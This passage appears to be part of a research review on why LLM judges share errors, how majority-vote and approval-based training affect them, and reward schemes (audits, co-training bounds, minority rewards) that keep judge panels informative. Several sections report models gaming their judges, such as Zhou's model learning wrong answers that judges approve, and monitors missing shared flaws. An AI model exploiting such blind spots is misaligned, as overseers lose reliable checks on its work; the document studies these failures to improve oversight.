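Agreement between models from different companies has similar limits. When GPT-4.1 and one of three Claude models both answered a science question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 50% to 71% of the time. Their general tendencies to choose certain answer letters would have produced matches 27% to 38% of the time. Each comparison covers only 12 to 15 questions, and Ding notes that some of the official answers may be wrong.

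*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found a similar pattern when three models diagnosed students' difficulties from mathematics tutoring transcripts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but 0.52 to 0.60 with an agreed human diagnosis.

Judges may also agree because they respond to the same superficial qualities. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score texts by 32 models on 100 writing tasks. One text was a pitch to investors for a tutoring company in China. The judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and projections, but missed that a 2021 policy had banned the business. When the judges had to recall relevant knowledge before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT's to 3.7, while Gemini still gave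 9.9.

This procedure lowered the correlation between judges' scores from 0.64 to 0.43 for texts by one model and from 0.67 to 0.53 for texts by another. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement was superficial. However, the procedure also had each judge write its own scoring criteria, which would reduce agreement even if the original scores were well founded. In a separate comparison, giving judges the same five headings restored 62% of the agreement. The pitch is therefore better evidence of a shared blind spot than the overall fall in agreement is.

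Their study also found that the three judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual texts correlated at only 0.72. The rankings agreed more closely because averaging over 100 tasks removes much of the disagreement, and because the models ranged from barely coherent to very capable, which made them easier to tell apart. A developer who uses scores to reward individual outputs has neither advantage.

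Further statistical analysis of the same scores can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes. If all the judges overrate an answer by the same amount, their scores look the same as they would for a better answer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that detecting such errors requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

Logic can sometimes provide that evidence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share a mistake. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone proved that at least 11% were false. The check can't catch models that accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are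 consistent.

### Why separate judges err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, were similar in size, or had the same architecture (where known).

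Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, suggest three causes of shared mistakes: overlapping training data, training on other models' outputs, and similar alignment methods. To rule out the possibility that some questions are simply hard for every model, they estimated each question's difficulty from the other models' failures. They looked for pairs of models that failed together more often than difficulty would predict, especially on easy questions. Judges with more of this overlap with a model were more likely to approve its wrong answers, with a correlation of about 0.5. The study doesn't establish how much each cause contributes.

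Whether two judges come from different companies is a poor guide to whether their errors are independent. On Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read verdicts from models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

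The formula for joint errors shows why the benefit is so small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they will both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. The gain disappears if the replacement model accepts 26% of false claims instead of 20%.

How models write may be a better guide to their shared mistakes than who made them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. Among 38 models, pairs whose text had less structure in common by this measure gave fewer identical wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the relationship was modest. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers accounted for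 this structure.

Some apparent mistakes may come from faulty answer keys. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with 15 models whose estimates of unfamiliar quantities tended to miss in the same direction. An audit found possible mistakes in the answer key for 5.5% of the questions, but removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%.

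### Whether stronger models err more alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that the errors of more accurate models overlap more, even when the models come from different companies and have different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. In a separate test, all nine AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy.

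Newer evidence mostly points the same way. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective count fell to 1.93, below the 2.09 that seven judges with the original average correlation would have. Chen found that GPT-5.5 and other recent models still failed together. However, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of the two best models, versions of Claude and Gemini, across 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 among weaker models. But this is a single pair, and Kohli found that another Claude and Gemini pair had the most similar errors on the panel.

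Judges' errors can become more correlated even as the judges make fewer errors in common. Two judges that are each wrong on 40% of items, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, are both wrong on 23% of items. Two stronger judges that are each wrong on 10% of items, with an error correlation of 0.6, are both wrong on 6%. But the second strong judge catches 36% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 42% for the weaker pair. A panel of stronger judges can therefore be more accurate even though each additional judge is less useful as a check.

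### Shared mistakes are not herding

None of Kohli's judges saw another's verdict, and each may have relied entirely on its own reading of the item. They were wrong on the same items because they misread them in the same way, or because the most common human label was itself questionable. Kohli calls this correlation "herding", but it isn't herding in the sense defined earlier.

Herding and shared mistakes may produce the same table of verdicts, but an experimenter can distinguish them by changing what the judges see. If hiding earlier verdicts makes the agreement disappear, the judges were following one another. Repeating the process also helps, because herding can lead to a different result each time. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, separate runs with the same model favoured different songs because early choices differed by chance. Shared mistakes tend to recur. In Ding's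 study, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the science questions for every person who ran them.

Shared mistakes and herding also reinforce each other. In the earlier example of judges who vote in turn, the two matching verdicts that start a herd are wrong about 16% of the time. If the first two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.391, that would rise to 23%. Every later judge that treats the two verdicts as independent evidence would still follow them.

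## What happens when agreement is the training reward

Rewarding agreement during training can make a panel's shared mistakes more frequent, whereas a voting rule leaves them unchanged. The usual method is majority-vote training, which lets a model learn from questions without supplied answers. Zuo and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2025 for models that solve mathematics problems. Most of the evidence still concerns models that solve problems, not judges that assess solutions.

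### How majority-vote training works

Each round has four steps.

1. The model answers the same question many times, with enough randomness for its answers to differ.
2. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which the training program treats as correct.
3. Each sampled answer earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training algorithm makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the updated model starts the next round.

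This is the λ = 1 case of the payoff formula, with more samples from the same model in place of other judges. The outcome therefore depends on what the model tends to say at the start of training.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. With nine samples, the pseudo-label is right 73% of the time. A right answer is rewarded 83% of the time and a wrong answer 41% of the time, so training makes the right answer more likely. Once the model is right 70% of the time, the pseudo-label is right 90% of the time, and the next update favors the right answer more strongly.

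If the model starts at 40% instead, the pseudo-label is right 27% of the time, and wrong answers earn the reward twice as often as right ones. At 30%, the pseudo-label is right 10% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model to opposite extremes on two questions where it was almost equally unsure.

The average can still improve. If 70% of questions start at 60% and the rest at 40%, the model's average accuracy is 54%. If training runs to the end on each question separately, accuracy rises to 70%, although the model now always fails on the other 30% of questions. A very large vote would have been right on the same 70% before training. Training has taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting. That saves money, but it doesn't correct any of the wrong majorities. (In practice, training on one question also changes the answers to others, for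 better or worse.)

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can be the most common with fewer than half the samples if the wrong answers differ from one another, but a wrong answer can also be the most common if enough samples share it. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 32 samples, of which 18 share one wrong answer, 10 are right and four give other wrong answers. Its training algorithm compares each sample's reward with the average for the question, which here is 18/32, or 0.56. The 18 wrong samples score 0.44 above the average and become more likely, while the 10 right ones score 0.56 below it and become less likely.

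This kind of training uses only how each sample's reward differs from the average, so unanimous samples have no direct effect. If a model makes the same mistake in every sample, the training neither strengthens nor corrects the mistake.

### Wrong majorities and sampling noise

A pseudo-label can be wrong for two reasons, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate. The answer that the model would give most often over unlimited samples may itself be wrong. Or that answer may be right, but a small batch of samples happens to favour another. For a question with two possible answers,

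chance of a wrong pseudo-label = B + (1 − 2B)V

where B is 1 if the model's long-run majority is wrong and 0 if it is right, and V is the chance that the batch's majority differs from the long-run one. In the example with nine samples, V is 27% for both questions. The pseudo-label is therefore wrong 27% of the time when B is 0 and 73% of the time when B is 1.

Wang and colleagues show that V falls exponentially with the number of samples. With 101 samples instead of nine, V is about 2%. The question that starts at 60% then gets a correct pseudo-label 98% of the time, but the one that starts at 40% gets a wrong one 98% of the time, because its right answer is rewarded only when sampling noise makes it the pseudo-label, and more samples reduce that noise.

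Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the 30 hard problems of the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. During training, the share of samples that gave the most common answer rose to nearly 100%. The pseudo-labels were almost all wrong throughout, and accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. Agreement can therefore become nearly complete without any gain in accuracy, although accuracy in this run started too low to fall much.

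The results are less extreme with a more capable model. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME problems, once with majority votes and once with the true answers. Agreement rose much faster with majority votes. Accuracy also improved, but it levelled off at about the time agreement reached its limit.

Yang and colleagues report that majority-vote training raised this model's average accuracy across three mathematics benchmarks from 33.2% to 51.6%. Training on the true answers raised it to 78.7%, but that figure is a ceiling rather than a fair comparison, because the model was tested on the same questions whose answers it had trained on.

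Wang and colleagues try to limit the effect of sampling noise by making updates gentler when the samples disagree. Their method matched or beat the best of three existing methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, though in two of the 24 every method collapsed. The method can't protect against a wrong answer that gets nearly all the votes, because that answer looks as reliable as a right one.

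Majorities across several different models can be wrong less often than majorities across samples from one model, which may be why consensus across models was a better reward than a model's own majority in *LLMs as a Jury*. But that training result comes from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which models' wrong answers rarely coincide. A consensus reward would count a wrong answer as correct whenever all the models gave it. In the paper, four models from different companies all gave the same wrong answer on only 0.4% of the MATH-500 problems, but on 3% of hard science questions and 14.3% of questions in a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question.

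### What lies behind the average gains

Majority-vote training often produces gains, but they depend on the type of question. Wang and colleagues tested the standard method on five models and six benchmarks. The counts below group their results by answer format.

| Answer format | Combinations tested | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell | Training collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open (mathematics) | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
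| Multiple choice (science and mathematics) | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The largest fall was from 39.5% to 10.9%, for Qwen2.5-1.5B on multiple-choice mathematics. Two of the other falls were less than one percentage point. The benchmarks differ in more than format, so the table isn't a controlled comparison, but the pattern is what the theory predicts, since wrong answers are more likely to match when there are fewer options.

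An average can also hide losses on individual questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed each problem through training. Across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6% of problems "degraded", meaning the model could solve them at first but became much less accurate, and 0.7% were "learned", meaning the model went from failing them to solving them.

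The table gives each model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, and the share of MATH-500 problems that degraded or were learned.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3% | 24.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3% | 42.3% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Qwen3-4B lost very little because it could already solve about three quarters of the problems reliably enough for the right answer to win the vote. Llama on MATH-500 accounted for nearly four fifths of all the degraded problems, so the overall figure of 21.6% mostly reflects one weak model's results.

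The figures for that model are also hard to reconcile. Lin, Kuai and colleagues report that its accuracy on the degraded problems fell by an average of 63 percentage points. If more than half of the problems degraded that much, overall accuracy on MATH-500 should have fallen by about 34 points, and no other group of problems improved nearly enough to offset that. Yet their main results show it rising from 43.9% to 52.1%. Perhaps the two measurements come from different stages of training. In the runs of Wang and colleagues, the same model on the same benchmark could still solve about 90% of the problems that its majority vote solved at the start. Majority-vote training probably does make weak models worse at some problems they could once solve, but the share may be well below half.

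The small share of learned problems also understates the benefit. A problem that the model solves 60% of the time before training and 100% afterwards doesn't count as learned, but the improvement matters to anyone who needs a right answer on the first attempt. The gains are real, though they come mainly from making the model more consistent. Lin, Kuai and colleagues call this "sharpening" and regard most of the reported gains as an illusion of learning.

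### Protecting minority answers

Lin, Kuai and colleagues found that right answers can often still win the vote for a brief period early in training. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first and almost never in the last third of training. While the winning answer was still changing often between rounds, 41% of samples were right, compared with 3% once it had settled.

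A developer doesn't need to know the true answers to track how often the winning answer changes. A fall in this rate means the model is settling on an answer, which may be right or wrong.

The proposed remedy, TTRL-Guard, acts while the vote is still unstable. It reduces the reward for matching the majority and gives a small reward to any other answer that makes up at least a quarter of the samples. If the model settles on one answer after a period of competition, the method skips some of the updates on that problem. Average accuracy was 29.2% for Llama, 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 59.7% for Qwen3-4B, two to five points higher than with ordinary majority-vote training. Protecting minority answers on its own gained about two to three and a half points.

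The largest relative gain was on the 2025 AIME problems, where Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 15.6% to 24.1%. There are only 30 problems, so this amounts to two or three more solved. In a separate comparison, the share of degraded problems for Llama on MATH-500 fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

The method works best when the model starts out right 30% to 70% of the time. If the model is almost never right, there is no correct minority to protect. The small reward also goes to wrong minority answers, because the method has no way to distinguish them from right ones. Like the subsidy for dissent that Brandl and colleagues propose, the reward keeps alternative answers from disappearing before new evidence can matter. In majority-vote training, however, the only new evidence is more samples from the same model.

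On a panel of judges, the one-quarter threshold would exclude the cases where dissent matters most. If only one judge in nine reports a flaw, its verdict has 11% of the votes and would earn nothing.

### From problem solvers to judges

The feedback in the two-answer example applies directly to a judge that must say "sound" or "flawed". Such a judge is in three ways more exposed to it than a model that solves problems.

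Judges that are wrong about a program all give the same verdict, because only one wrong verdict is possible. Solvers can give different wrong answers. Suppose four solvers are all wrong on the same 10% of problems, and each independently has a 50% chance of giving the most popular wrong answer. All four then give that answer on only 0.5⁴ × 10%, or about 0.6%, of problems. Four judges that are all wrong on the same 10% of programs agree on the wrong verdict for the full 10%.

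A wrong pseudo-label also does more damage when only two verdicts are possible, because it makes every reward wrong. Suppose instead that many answers are possible, and that five of 32 samples share a wrong answer, two are right and the other 25 all give different wrong answers. The pseudo-label is wrong, but 25 of the 32 rewards are still correct, because those 25 samples deserve 0 and get 0. This effect helps explain why Shen and colleagues found that about 94% of rewards were correct in one training run, even though most of the errors were rewards for wrong answers.

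Finally, flaws are often rare and hard to see, so the long-run majority is most likely to be wrong on the flawed items. In the earlier example, one item in twenty is flawed, and the monitor flags 40% of flawed items and 5% of sound ones. The effect of majority-vote training depends on whether the monitor has a 40% chance of flagging each flaw, or flags half of the flaws 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The table assumes that training runs to the end on each item separately.

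| | Before training | After, if every flaw starts at 40% | After, if half start at 70% and half at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Agreement between two samples | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Flaws caught | 40% | 0% | 50% |

In both cases, accuracy and agreement improve, even though one of the two monitors no longer catches any flaws.

Few studies have directly tested judges that learn from majority votes. The closest is *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to judge answers to questions about images. The model answered each short-answer question several times. If at least five answers matched, the researchers paired the most common answer with a randomly chosen alternative. The model then judged each pair in both orders, and trained on its own reasoning only where it had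 preferred the majority answer both times. For captions and other long answers, the researchers had the model insert errors into one version, so they knew in advance which version was better.

After four rounds, the judge's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 53.8% on one benchmark and from 49.9% to 53.9% on another. The votes can't account for all of the improvement, because the biggest gain on the first benchmark was on general instructions, which resemble the questions with inserted errors more than the short-answer questions decided by vote. On short questions about images, which are closer to those decided by vote, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 68.9%. On safety it barely changed, from 31.7% to 32.9%, perhaps because neither method of building pairs taught the judge what makes a reply unsafe.

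This study used votes on answers rather than on verdicts, so the judge's labels could benefit from the tendency of wrong answers to differ from one another. Developers who train judges without true labels may get better results by using votes on answers where they can, and training the judge on the resulting labels.

CoVerRL, a method by Pan and colleagues, trains one model both to solve problems and to verify solutions. It uses consensus answers to train the verifier, which then helps filter the pseudo-labels. In tests by Lin, Kuai and colleagues, CoVerRL beat ordinary majority-vote training by an average of 3.5 points for Llama, 1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.4 for Qwen3-4B. These scores measure problem solving, not verification. Shen and colleagues warn that the verifier can learn errors from a wrong consensus and then approve the same mistakes.

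### Training a model to satisfy its judges

Judges' approval can also be the training reward for the model they assess. The judges' standards may then stay the same while the model's answers change to suit them.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with Qwen3-4B on school mathematics. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the true answers. It then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and repeated the process with new questions. Zhou checked the results against true answers to 1,319 other questions, which neither the model nor the judge saw.

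After two rounds, the judge approved 94% of answers, up from 72%, but accuracy was still about 20%. The trained model's wrong answers were more convincing even to the judge from before training. On a smaller set of questions, that judge accepted 89% of them, compared with 65% of the original model's wrong answers. The new wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly presented, but their arithmetic was wrong.

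Using a panel of judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou had Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges assess the answers, and accepted an answer only if all three approved it. In one run, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Across three runs, it accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training. If the judges' errors in that one run had been independent, all three would have approved the same wrong answer about 47% of the time after training, rather than 55%.

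Zhou also used the strict panel's approval as the reward, which comes closer to training on consensus. After training, the panel accepted 73% of wrong answers, up from 41%, while accuracy didn't change. A larger judge that had no part in the training accepted 85%, up from 56%. The model had evidently learned something about what makes judges in general accept an answer.

Several features of the experiment limit how far the result generalizes. The model had to answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that it could learn to make convincing. When it could reason first, it was right about 80% of the time, and approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. That gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because even a judge that approves everything overstates accuracy only by that share. When the experiment was repeated with a Gemma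 model, approval rose in only three of five runs.

The flat accuracy is also weaker evidence against using the judge's approval as a reward than it appears, because training on the true answers raised accuracy by only about three points in the same set-up. Stronger evidence is that approval rose more than accuracy when the judge's approval was the reward, but hardly more when the reward came from the true answers.

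The judge could often recognize these mistakes when it answered the question itself first. It accepted 72% of the wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one given.

### When models learn from a panel of peers

Training for a panel's approval can also go along with large gains in accuracy. In *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel*, Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained three models of similar ability that answer questions about images. Each model wrote 15 answers to every question, and all three scored the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, coherence and complexity. The researchers averaged the scores and trained each model to prefer the best answer to the worst, using only pairs in which the best answer scored very highly and far above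 the worst.

After three rounds, the models' average score on 15 benchmarks had risen from about 48 to 57, and the gains appeared to be levelling off. These benchmarks have known answers, so the improvement reflects more than the panel's approval. Some of it may come from familiar material, since one of the three models gained an average of 16.5 points on the four benchmarks whose training questions were in the models' data, but about 7 points on the other eleven.

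Training the same model on existing true answers to the questions gave an average of 54, three points lower than training on the panel's preferences. Hernandez and colleagues describe those answers as short and noisy, so the comparison doesn't show that a panel's preferences are better than accurate labels.

The models probably gained from one another's strengths. When Hernandez and colleagues added a fourth model with little or no training in reading text in images, it learned to do so from the others' answers. Zhou's model could learn only from its own answers, few of which were right. A model can learn something new from a panel if one member already gets it right and the others can recognize a good answer, but the panel can't correct a mistake that all its members share.

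Hernandez and colleagues did not reward the models for matching the rest of the panel's scores, so the models had little reason to suppress an unusual judgment, whereas a judge rewarded for agreement would have one. The study also didn't measure how often the panel approved wrong answers. The gains are compatible with the problem Zhou found, because a model can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become harder for the panel to detect.

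## Rewards and procedures that keep judges informative

Agreement is more useful for training when the learners that agree have seen different evidence. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) uses this idea to classify web pages, for example to find the home pages of university courses. One learner sees only the words on a page, and the other sees only the words in links that point to it. Both start from only a few labelled pages. Each then labels the new pages it classifies most confidently, and the other trains on those labels.

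This method, called co-training, assumes that either view alone is enough to classify a page and that the two views are independent given the page's true class. Independence seems plausible because different people usually write a page and the links to it. If the views are independent in this way, training can start from a weak rule of thumb, and for many kinds of classifier, unlabelled pages can then raise accuracy as high as desired. Blum and Mitchell remark that a result this strong is also a reason to doubt the independence assumption.

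### How disagreement can limit error

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, show how to estimate error from disagreement alone. Suppose judges A and B have independent evidence given the truth. Let d be the share of B's "flawed" verdicts on which A says "sound". If d is below one half, and A also agrees with most of B's "sound" verdicts, then with enough unlabelled items

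share of flawed items that A misses ≤ d / (1 − 2d)

If B's "flawed" verdicts were all correct, d would be the share of flaws that A misses. Some of these verdicts are wrong, but under these conditions at least a fraction 1 − 2d of them are correct. A misses flaws at its usual rate among the correct verdicts, so that rate times 1 − 2d can't exceed d.

Suppose 10% of items are flawed, and judges A and B each catch 95% of flaws and flag 1% of sound items. A then disagrees with 13% of B's flags. Without knowing any true answers, a developer could conclude that A misses at most 18% of flaws, though it actually misses 5%.

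The bound gives no guarantee for the weaker judges from the earlier example, which catch 60% of flaws and flag 5% of sound items, because A would disagree with 64% of B's flags, and that is above the limit. It also gives no guarantee for judges that pass everything, because B never flags anything. Judges that swap the two labels would agree as often as honest ones, so the developer still needs a few labelled items to tell which label means what.

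Shared training data breaks the independence condition. Suppose both judges have learned from the same tutorials that a dangerous coding pattern is harmless, and 40% of flaws involve that pattern. They catch every other flaw and raise no false alarms. Because they never disagree, the formula gives a miss rate of zero, when the true rate is 40%. Dasgupta and colleagues concede that independence is at best approximately true in practice.

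Two models that read the same file have almost the same view, and Blum and Mitchell note that learners may learn nothing from identical views. A developer could make the judges more independent by having one read the code while the other sees only what happens when it runs. Even then, both judges could miss a subtle flaw that is hard to spot in the code and hard to trigger.

### How often audits must occur

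If judges' errors may be related, a developer can pay for accuracy on audit items, whose true answers the developer knows and the judges don't. Suppose a share q of items are audit items, placed at random. A correct verdict on one of these earns R, and matching a peer on any other item earns 1. A judge that thinks an item is flawed with probability p, and expects its peer to pass it with probability s, does better to flag it if

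qR(2p − 1) > (1 − q)(2s − 1)

In the example of rare flaws, a judge that finds evidence of a flaw is 57% sure the item is flawed. The table shows how many items must be audits for the judge to report this evidence even if its peer passes everything. In the last column, the developer has added flawed items to the audits until half of the audit items are flawed.

| Reward for a correct audit verdict | Audits needed if 10% of them are flawed | Audits needed if half are flawed |
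|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 28% |
| 10 | 41% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 6.5% | 0.4% |

Raising the reward makes rare audits sufficient in theory, but a few very large rewards would make training updates erratic. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spot Check Equivalence* that harsh penalties for human workers would make very few checks sufficient, but most real payment schemes can't include negative payments.

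Adding flawed items to the audits helps because a judge that finds evidence of a flaw is then more likely to be looking at an audit item and to be right that the item is flawed. It also gives judges more reason to inspect. Inspecting items instead of passing them all raises accuracy by only 1.5 points with ordinary audits, but by 27.5 points when half of the audit items are flawed.

The drawback is that judges will flag items on weaker evidence and raise more false alarms. If the developer creates the extra flaws artificially, judges may also learn to recognize them. Judges could then be accurate on the audits and follow their peers on everything else.

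Audits of samples with extra flaws don't measure ordinary performance. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes two audits of an automated system that flags unsupported claims. The system's precision (the share of its flags that were right) differed between a representative sample of 288 responses and a sample of 550 with extra difficult cases. Other AI models supplied the audit labels, so neither audit used ground truth. A reward based on such labels could teach a judge to share the auditing models' mistakes.

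The developer can also drop the reward for agreement and give a fixed reward for every item it doesn't audit. Gao and colleagues favour this arrangement because a judge's best report then doesn't depend on what the other judges report. Auditing any share of the items is enough to make honest reports earn more than dishonest ones, but a larger share may be needed to make careful inspection worthwhile. Gao and colleagues report that a peer-grading system of this kind worked well in a large class over three years.

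Xu and colleagues dispute the broader claim that peer prediction makes things worse. In their simulations, peer prediction responded to changes in effort about as well as checking 20% of tasks, as long as workers were already making a reasonable effort. They assume that workers report what they see and study how to keep them working, whereas Gao and colleagues want to rule out a panel that coordinates on a useless cue. Peer prediction may therefore help maintain good work, but a developer who suspects such coordination needs audits.

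Correcting a judge's verdicts can require relatively few verified labels. In tests on coding questions, *AURA* (2026) reports better corrected verdicts with about 101 and 279 verified examples than other methods achieved with 590 and 1,777. The method still needs some ground truth, but it needs less because it combines the labels with the judge's own verdicts.

### Paying for what a judge adds

Rewarding a judge for accuracy gives it no extra credit for catching flaws that the rest of the panel misses. The developer could instead base each judge's reward on the difference between the panel's score with and without its verdict. If two judges catch the same flaws, the second gets no reward for them because it doesn't improve the panel's score.

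Suppose two of the judges from the rare-flaw example form a panel that flags an item if either of them does. When one judge finds evidence of a flaw, flagging the item helps only if the item is flawed and the other judge has missed it, which has a probability of 23%. Flagging does harm if the item is sound and the other judge has passed it, which has a probability of 41%. Flagging therefore improves the expected score only if the scoring rule penalizes a missed flaw at least 1.8 times as heavily as a false alarm.

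Majority voting makes the reward infrequent. On a panel of nine independent judges that are each right 70% of the time, one judge's vote changes the result on only 14% of items. The developer also needs the true answer to calculate each reward.

Since the score without a judge doesn't depend on that judge's verdict, this reward gives the judge the same incentive as the panel's whole score. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) found that training on a group's whole score can make the group less accurate. They trained the image classifiers in each group either separately or jointly, to make the group's combined prediction as accurate as possible. With eight different designs, separate training gave better combined accuracy on new images, by 4 to 14 percentage points. For groups of five ResNet-18 networks, accuracy was 68.1%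 with separate training and 62.7% with joint training.

The explanation starts from an identity:

group error = average individual error − diversity

When predictions are numbers and error is squared distance from the truth, diversity is the average squared distance of the members' predictions from the group's mean. Suppose two judges each give a flawed program a 70% chance of being flawed. If they instead report 100% and 40%, the average is still 70%, so the group's error stays at 0.09. But diversity rises from 0 to 0.09, and the average individual error rises by the same amount, from 0.09 to 0.18.

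Training on the group's error does not discourage such offsetting biases, which Jeffares and colleagues call learner collusion. The biases cancel on the training examples but not reliably on new ones. The experiments used classifiers trained together from scratch, so the effect may be weaker for language models that already judge well. A developer can reduce the risk by training each judge separately for accuracy and using its contribution to the panel only to decide whether to include it.

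### Penalizing shared errors

Negative correlation learning, which *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999) introduced for neural networks, puts a penalty on correlation directly into each network's training. With squared error, the quantity that network i tries to minimize is

(its prediction − truth)² − κ(its prediction − group average)²

At κ = 0, training rewards each network only for accuracy. As κ rises, it also rewards differing from the group. *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* shows that κ = 1 is equivalent to training the whole group as a single machine. This explains why the method tends to fit noise in the training data, which is also the danger with the group's score.

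A penalty for agreement has to take the true answers into account, because penalizing all matching verdicts would punish good judges most. Two independent judges that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions, while two that guess agree on half, so the guessers would receive the smaller penalty. On audit items, where the true answers are known, a developer can limit the penalty to shared mistakes, but needs many flawed items to measure how often two judges miss the same ones.

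### Rewards for being right when others are wrong

Rewarding everyone equally for accuracy can lead a group to consider too little evidence. *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2016) models predictions that depend on up to 10,000 independent factors of varying importance. Each agent looks at one factor and votes accordingly, and agents copy the choices of those that receive larger rewards. The table shows the results under three rewards.

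| When a correct vote pays | Which factors agents watch | Group accuracy with 10,000 factors |
|---|---|---|
| Always, at a fixed rate | Almost all watch the most important one | Lowest of the three |
| Always, but correct voters share a fixed prize | The top 10% | About 65% |
| Only if fewer than half of the others are right | All, in proportion to importance | Close to 100% |

Spreading agents evenly over all the factors gives about 80%, better than the shared prize. In code review, rewarding judges only for accuracy might similarly lead them all to check for the most common kind of flaw.

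But the model assumes that agents always vote for what they see. A judge that can choose its verdict has an incentive to dissent regardless of what it sees. Suppose nine judges review items from the rare-flaw example, and one of them finds nothing. If its peers report honestly, passing the item earns the minority reward less than 0.002% of the time, because most of the others would have to flag a sound item. Flagging it earns the reward about 0.8% of the time. A judge seeking the reward should therefore flag the item even though it found nothing.

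Mann (2022), in *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition*, derives a reward that avoids this problem when agents vote in turn. Every correct verdict earns a reward, but the reward shrinks with each earlier agent that gave the same verdict. If each agent's own evidence is right with probability a, the reward is multiplied by (1 − a)/a for each of those earlier agents.

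In the earlier cascade, a was 0.7, and two "sound" verdicts made every later judge say "sound". Mann's rule would then pay 0.18 for a correct "sound" and 1 for a correct "flawed". If the third judge's evidence points to a flaw, the program is still sound with probability 0.7, but the judge earns 0.13 on average by saying "sound" and 0.30 by saying "flawed". If its evidence points to "sound", it earns an average of 0.17 by saying "sound" and 0.07 by saying "flawed". Either way, the judge earns more by following its evidence. With nine judges, the majority is again right 90% of the time, up from 84% in the cascade, but the typical judge becomes less accurate.

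Mann finds that even a smaller reduction in the reward usually helps, whereas rewarding agents for copying sharply lowers the group's accuracy. The result assumes that the states are equally likely, that the evidence is independent and not systematically misleading, and that the true answer eventually becomes known. If only one program in twenty were flawed, the reward for a correct "flawed" verdict would also have to be 19 times the reward for a correct "not flawed" verdict to keep judges following their evidence.

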